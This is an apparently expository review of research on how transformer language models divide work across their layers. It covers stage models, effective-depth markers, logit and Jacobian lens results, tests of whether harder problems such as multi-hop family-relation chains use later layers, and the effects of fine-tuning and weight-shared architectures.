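*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Lee and colleagues, 2024) proposes four stages, based on evidence from 16 models in the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2 families. The models have 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

| Stage | What the layers do | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Join tokens into words and names | Attention to nearby tokens, and severe damage without the first layer |
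| Feature engineering | Build features that depend on context | Word meaning is easiest to decode, but the next token is still uncertain |
| Prediction ensembling | Turn features into likely next tokens | Prediction neurons appear |
| Residual sharpening | Suppress unlikely tokens | Suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and MLP outputs grow |

The first two stages mostly prepare input for later layers and the last two mostly write the prediction, so in this account the change falls around the middle of the network.

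In four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, Lad and colleagues deleted one layer at a time or swapped two adjacent layers. Deleting or moving the first layer ruined every model's predictions, spreading probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in some models, but not in GPT-2. The middle layers were much more robust, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues report that models kept 72–95% of their original top predictions.

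These results distinguish the two ends of the network from the middle. They can't show where feature engineering ends and prediction ensembling begins, because both stages lie in the robust region. A survival rate of 72–95% also means that altering a single layer changed 5–28% of the top predictions, so the middle layers are not dispensable.

The attention evidence concerns the first stage. Heads in early layers attend mostly to the last few tokens, and this preference weakens with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, one head in layer 2 helps assemble words that the tokenizer has split into four pieces. From the last piece of such a word, it attends most strongly to the first piece, which it does not do for unrelated tokens. Csordás and colleagues object that weaker attention to nearby tokens may only mean that later layers read from further away. They add that the decline is too gradual to mark a boundary.

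For the second stage, Lad and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the residual stream to predict whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers, where the logit lens still gave very uncertain predictions. The streams contained word meanings before they contained a clear next token, although a classifier can't show whether later layers use those meanings.

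The evidence for the third and fourth stages is mainly counts of prediction and suppression neurons. As in GPT-2 medium, prediction neurons began to appear at about the middle of the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them near the end. Prediction neurons were most common at about 85% of the depth. The logit lens's prediction approached the final one fastest where prediction neurons were becoming more common.

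The counts use only output weights, so they are less reliable for the five Qwen and Llama models in the sample, whose neurons can have negative activations. The counts also leave out indirect effects.

To test the sharpening stage, Lad and colleagues ran blocks of five layers twice. Repeating blocks in the second half of the network made predictions more certain than repeating earlier blocks did. However, *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* reports that on questions about family relations, the final layers of almost all the pretrained models tested made predictions less certain again. This would fit the entropy neurons found in last layers, and it suggests that the end of the network does more than sharpen predictions.

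Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that one layer may take part in several stages, and that individual tokens may follow different paths.

### Three markers of effective depth

Csordás and colleagues use the term effective depth for the part of a network that builds new features, as opposed to the later part that adjusts the prediction. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, turned this idea into three numbers that they could compare across models. Each number is the layer at which one of these changes occurs:

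- **Cosine sign:** the average cosine between what layers add and the stream they add it to changes from negative to positive.
- **Divergence:** the KL divergence between the logit lens's prediction and the final one drops below half of its highest value at any layer.
- **Overlap:** the five most likely tokens under the logit lens first share more than 30% of their members, on average, with the final top five.

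They applied these markers to Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The table gives the results for the base models on HellaSwag, with layers counted from 0 and the share of total depth in brackets.

| Model | Layers | Cosine sign | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B (maths version) | 28 | 16 (61%) | 20 (75%) | 23 (86%) |
| 7B (maths version) | 28 | 16 (61%) | 23 (86%) | 24 (89%) |
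| 14B | 48 | 27 (58%) | 40 (85%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32B | 64 | 43 (69%) | 60 (95%) | 61 (97%) |

In the 14B model, the earliest and latest markers are 18 layers apart, more than a third of the network.

The cosine marker comes first because it doesn't involve the unembedding. It changes sign when layers start to strengthen what is already in the stream, even if that content has little effect on any token's logit. The other two markers come later because they depend on the logit lens, which misses information that the unembedding can't decode.

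Overlap can lag behind divergence because it gives all five tokens equal weight. Suppose the final prediction puts 90% of its probability on one token, and the logit lens at layer 40 also puts 90% on that token, but its other four top tokens differ from the final prediction's. The overlap is then 20%, which is below the threshold. But if the lens gives the final prediction's other likely tokens a hundredth of their final probability, the divergence is only about 0.5, compared with about 11 if the lens spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens.

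The divergence marker has its own weakness, because its threshold depends on the single layer with the highest value. If the divergence is 20 at layer 0 and 9 at layer 1, it has fallen by more than half, so the marker gives layer 1 even if nothing else changes for twenty more layers. Something like this may explain a strange result in Hu and colleagues' data. For a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the marker gives layer 20 on HellaSwag and layer 24 on competition maths, but layer 1 on GSM8K. They acknowledge that the two logit-lens markers are somewhat unstable.

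The trend with model size also depends on the marker. When the sign of the cosine marks the boundary, the number of layers after it rises from 11 in the 1.5B model to 20 in the 32B model, but when overlap marks it, the number falls from 4 to 2. Hu and colleagues conclude from the rise that larger models contain more layers that don't help to build features. The two smaller base models were also specialised for maths, so some of the differences in the table may come from training rather than size.

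### The layer where an answer letter wins

The boundary is sharper when measured using only the answer letters in multiple-choice questions. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used the logit lens to rank these letters at each layer, then found the layer where the model's final choice gained most in average rank.

On 100 questions from the CommonsenseQA benchmark, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B's top-ranked letter jumped from 26%, about the level of guessing, to 87% at layer 25. It barely changed in later layers and ended at 86%. Llama 3.1 8B made its largest jump at layer 18 of 32, from 24% to 63%, but later layers raised its accuracy to 80%. Its answers were less settled at layer 18 than the name "hard decision layer" suggests.

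Some layer always has the largest gain, even if the ranking improves gradually, so the size of the jump is the evidence for a real boundary. With the same measure and the same questions, the jump came at 56% of the depth in Llama but at 80% in Granite 3.3 2B, a 40-layer model from IBM.

### Half of the depth or nine-tenths

In experiments that skipped layers of Llama 3.1 70B, the boundary fell at about half of the model's depth. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the Jacobian lens shows a middle band from about 38% to 92% of the depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the next token dominates only after that band. These results appear to conflict for a layer at 70% depth, for example. Skipping that layer in Llama hardly affects later layers, but in Claude a layer at that depth is within the band whose contents later layers use.

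| What changes | Model | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|
| The Jacobian lens starts to show concepts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 38% |
| Skipping a layer starts to have little effect on later layers | Llama 3.1 70B | about 50% |
| Prediction neurons appear | 16 models | about 50% |
| The final answer letter gains most in rank | Llama 3.1 8B | 56% |
| Layers start to strengthen the stream's content | Qwen 2.5 14B | 58% |
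| The logit lens's divergence falls below half its peak | Qwen 2.5 14B | 85% |
| The next token starts to dominate the Jacobian lens | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 92% |
| The logit lens's top five start to match the final ones | Qwen 2.5 14B | 96% |

Most of the apparent conflict disappears if we separate what the stream contains from what one layer adds to it. Suppose layer 30 of an 80-layer model writes a concept to the stream, where it stays and is used by layers 60 to 70. A lens applied at layer 56 would show this concept, but skipping layer 56 would have little effect on later layers because what layer 30 wrote would still be in the stream. The same model can therefore have both a long middle band and a half-depth boundary in the skipping experiment.

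The lower edge of the band, at 38%, is where the lens's readouts become concentrated on a few tokens and the stream begins to contain more of the lens's vectors than chance would explain, typically about 25 at a time. Layers may still be feeding one another after concepts become readable at this depth. Only the upper edge, at 92%, measures roughly the same thing as Hu and colleagues' two logit-lens markers, and it falls between them.

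Some tension remains, because the contents of the band change with depth. In Claude's silent arithmetic, the intermediate result appeared in earlier layers than the answer, so some layers within the band probably used results that others had just written. If steps like this also occur in the second half of Llama, the influence matrix might show them only faintly, because the lens's vectors account for less than 10% of the variance in Claude's stream. If the part along those vectors made up 7% of the squared length of what a later layer adds, losing all of that part would give an entry of only 0.26.

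The models may also differ. The skipping experiment gave a different pattern in Qwen 3 32B, which seemed to start combining information from different tokens only well past the middle of the network. Using both layer skipping and the Jacobian lens on one open model, with the same prompts, would show how much of the difference comes from the methods.

### Whether harder problems use later layers

If models used more of their layers for harder problems, a fixed boundary would be surprising. A layer that performs the second step of a problem needs the result of the first, so problems with more steps should need more layers.

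Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score. They skipped each layer at earlier tokens and measured its average effect on later layers at future tokens, $e_l$. The score is the average layer number, weighted by these effects:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

They calculated the score for the five difficulty levels of MATH, a collection of competition problems, and for different numbers of hops in MQuAKE, a set of factual questions. Each hop is one fact the model must look up to reach the next, such as finding a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace. With 20 examples per level, the score did not rise with difficulty or the number of hops.

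The score can reveal a shift towards later layers, but not heavier use of the layers already involved, so it can stay constant even when the model treats easy and hard problems differently. Suppose four layers have effects of 2, 3, 2 and 1, which gives a score of 2.25. If a harder problem doubles every effect, the score stays the same. If it doubles only the effect of layer 1, the score falls to 2.0, although the model is relying on its layers more than before.

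In a second test, Csordás and colleagues replaced one token's stream at a chosen layer with an average stream and measured how much the answer changed, to find how many layers the token still mattered for. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B's answer depended on all the tokens until about the middle of the network, and the numbers for later steps did not matter through more layers than those for earlier steps. In the Qwen 3 models, the tokens mattered through more layers, but how many layers again did not depend on the step. These observations come from single examples, and the pattern was less clear for a two-hop question.

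Hu and colleagues compared common-sense questions from HellaSwag, school maths from GSM8K and competition maths from AIME 2024, and found no consistent shift in where the change falls. In the 14B base model, the cosine marker moved from layer 27 on HellaSwag to layer 30 on both sets of maths problems, while the overlap marker stayed at layer 45. In the 32B base model, the cosine marker fell three layers later on the maths problems, and both logit-lens markers fell one to three layers earlier.

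*The Hard Decision Layer* reports nearly the same result for multiple-choice questions. The boundary stayed at layer 25 in Qwen on all four datasets and moved by at most one layer in Granite. In Llama it moved from layer 18 to layer 23 on SuperGPQA, which contains graduate-level questions. But Llama's final accuracy there was only 32%, not far above guessing, so the shift is weak evidence that Llama used more layers to solve them.

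### Models that reason at length

Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and they do much better on hard problems. Hu and colleagues tested whether such models also use more of their layers for each token by comparing the Qwen 2.5 base models with versions that DeepSeek had trained to reason this way.

| Model, on AIME 2024 | Cosine sign | Divergence | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
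| 14B base | 30 | 42 | 45 |
| 14B reasoning | 30 | 41 | 44 |
| 32B base | 46 | 59 | 60 |
| 32B reasoning | 46 | 57 | 58 |

The reasoning versions did not have later boundaries. Hu and colleagues conclude that these models improve by computing over more tokens rather than by computing more deeply at each one. A model can use all its layers to compute a result, write it down, and then start another pass from that result.

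The Jacobian lens provides separate evidence for this explanation. When researchers removed the strongest lens directions from Claude, its accuracy on GSM8K fell much less if it wrote out its working than if it had to answer immediately. Written steps seem to replace some of the intermediate results the model would otherwise have to hold in its middle layers. GSM8K is also a poor test of whether harder problems use more layers, because a model that writes out its working can spread a hard problem over more tokens without needing more layers for any of them.

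### Chains of family relations

*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* removes this possibility by requiring a one-token answer. Its test stories come from CLUTRR, a program that generates chains of family relations. In one two-hop story, Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. The prompt ends "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to supply "daughter". The paper tests pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters on chains of 2 to 10 hops, with 100 stories for each length and 14 possible answers.

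In all the models, the logit lens began to show family words with high probability about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In most smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long chains, but these models did poorly overall, so their results provide little evidence about how depth relates to difficulty. In some of the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier on short chains than on long ones.

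Part of that gap could come from different final accuracies. Suppose a model eventually answers 90% of short chains and 30% of long ones correctly, and both curves rise at the same relative pace. The curve for short chains passes 15% after a sixth of its rise, but the curve for long chains passes it only after half of its rise. On a graph, the curve for long chains would seem to start later, even if the model processed both kinds of story at the same speed.

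The researchers also traced how information moves between tokens. In stories where everyone was a sibling, they changed one relation to a parent, which changed the right answer from "brother" or "sister" to "uncle" or "aunt". They ran the model on the altered story and restored the original stream at one token and one layer. With $D$ for the logit lead of the original answer over the new one, the recovery score is

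$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{D_{\text{restored}}-D_{\text{altered}}}{D_{\text{original}}-D_{\text{altered}}}\right)$$

If the lead is 4 in the original story, −2 in the altered one and 1 after the restoration, the score is 0.5. A high score at the changed word means its information has not yet moved to later tokens, and a high score at the last token means the information has arrived there.

In longer chains, the score at the changed word generally began to fall at an earlier layer, so the word's information moved to other tokens sooner. The score at the last token also rose earlier on average. In a repeat of the test with more varied relations, information still left the changed word earlier in longer chains, but it no longer reached the last token earlier.

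### Why the results differ

The results from the family stories can be reconciled with the earlier null results. Csordás et al. and Hu et al. looked for a shift towards later layers on harder problems, but the clearest change in the family stories was that models began combining information earlier. A model that starts earlier uses more of its layers, but its depth score could stay the same or fall.

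Single-token answers also keep routine tokens from diluting the measurement. Hu and colleagues averaged their measures over all the tokens of an answer, most of which are routine words and symbols. If one token in fifty needed ten extra layers, the average boundary would move by only 0.2 layers. In a family story, the researchers measure only the token that requires the whole chain.

Controlled hop counts make the levels of difficulty easier to compare. HellaSwag and AIME differ in subject, vocabulary and format as well as difficulty, and any of these could shift a marker or hide a shift. Family stories of different lengths contain the same kinds of sentence. But controlled hop counts can't be the full explanation, because MQuAKE's hop counts are also known and the depth score still did not change. MQuAKE answers can be several tokens long, and the score measures effects on future tokens,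 so it may miss computation at the answer token itself.

The family stories also have a confound. Stories with more hops are longer, so a model might move information earlier because of the length and not because the reasoning is harder. The researchers used stories without irrelevant facts. Adding enough of these facts to make a two-hop story as long as a ten-hop one would separate the two explanations.

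### What fine-tuning changes

The researchers next trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 family stories to see whether models can learn to adapt their depth. They compared full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, with LoRA, which trains small additions to selected weight matrices, in this case only those in the attention sublayers.

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Depth at which the logit lens shows family words | Similar to the original model | Much earlier, especially in larger models |
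| Accuracy rises later for longer chains | No | Yes, especially in larger models |
| Layers that move information between tokens | Similar range to the original model | Many more |
| Chains of 11–15 hops, longer than in training | Performance holds up | Performance falls |
| General language ability | Kept | Lost |

With longer chains, the models in both cases moved information earlier and finished combining it later. Transformers can therefore learn to use more layers for harder problems, and this was clearest with full fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that a general language model is less able to do this because it needs some of its layers for other work, such as joining tokens into words. The loss of general ability under full fine-tuning supports this explanation, although the models were small and the training rewarded only the answer.

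Two other experiments found little change after fine-tuning. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal trained Qwen and Llama on multiple-choice questions with LoRA. Accuracy improved, but the answer letter became the top prediction at the same layer as before, which fits the LoRA results on family stories. Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic for 10,000 steps. Their summary measures suggested a large increase in depth, but in individual examples the change mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the answer. Training on the answers alone did not help. Full fine-tuning therefore does not reliably make a model use its layers in a new way.

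### Whether larger models compute something new

A larger model could use its extra layers for computations that a smaller one can't perform, or it could perform similar computations in smaller steps. To compare the two possibilities, Csordás and colleagues tried to predict the residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B from that of Qwen 2.5 1.5B. They fitted a separate linear map $f$ for every pair of layers, which makes 1,344 maps for models with 28 and 48 layers, and measured the relative error

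$$\frac{\lVert h^{14B}_l - f(h^{1.5B}_m)\rVert}{\lVert h^{14B}_l\rVert}$$

Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway through the small model tended to predict a layer halfway through the large one. If the large model had done its extra computation in a separate block of layers, that block should have been hard to predict from any layer of the small model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model more likely spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

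Part of this match is inevitable, because both streams start from the current token and end in a form that predicts the next one. The match between middle layers is better evidence, but a low error there shows only that most of the large model's stream is predictable. If a new computation made up 5% of the stream's squared length, a map that missed it but captured everything else would have an error of 22%. The Jacobian lens results show that a component of about this size can determine a model's answer. The experiment covers only one pair of models.

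Extra layers seem to help, whatever their role. Across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, Csordás and colleagues found that depth predicted performance even after controlling for the width of the stream and of the MLPs. This result is compatible with each layer taking a smaller step, as Liu and colleagues found in Pythia models.

### Models that reuse their layers

The architecture may discourage deep computation. Each layer in an ordinary transformer has its own weights, so a method learned in layer 10 is not available in layer 30 unless it is learned again there. MoEUT, an earlier design by Csordás and other colleagues, shares weights between layers, so the same operation is available at several depths.

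Csordás and colleagues trained MoEUT and ordinary transformers with 244 million parameters on arithmetic problems. Some models learned to predict both the question and the answer, as language models normally do, while others learned to predict only the answer. They then replaced individual tokens' streams with an average and examined four problems by eye. MoEUT used more of its layers than the ordinary transformer did, and the number it used seemed to vary more with the problem. Models that predicted only the answer also used more layers for it, perhaps because questions are unpredictable and modelling them takes up capacity.

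All the models trained from scratch on arithmetic, including the ordinary transformers, used later layers for later steps. So having separate weights for each layer doesn't force a transformer to process every step at the same depth. The fixed depth in Llama must depend at least partly on how it was trained.

More layers did not always give better results. Csordás and colleagues also tested the models on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training.

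| Model | Trained on questions and answers | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

When the models were trained to predict the questions as well as the answers, MoEUT used more of its depth than the ordinary transformer but solved fewer of the longer problems. It had an advantage only when the models were trained to predict just the answers.
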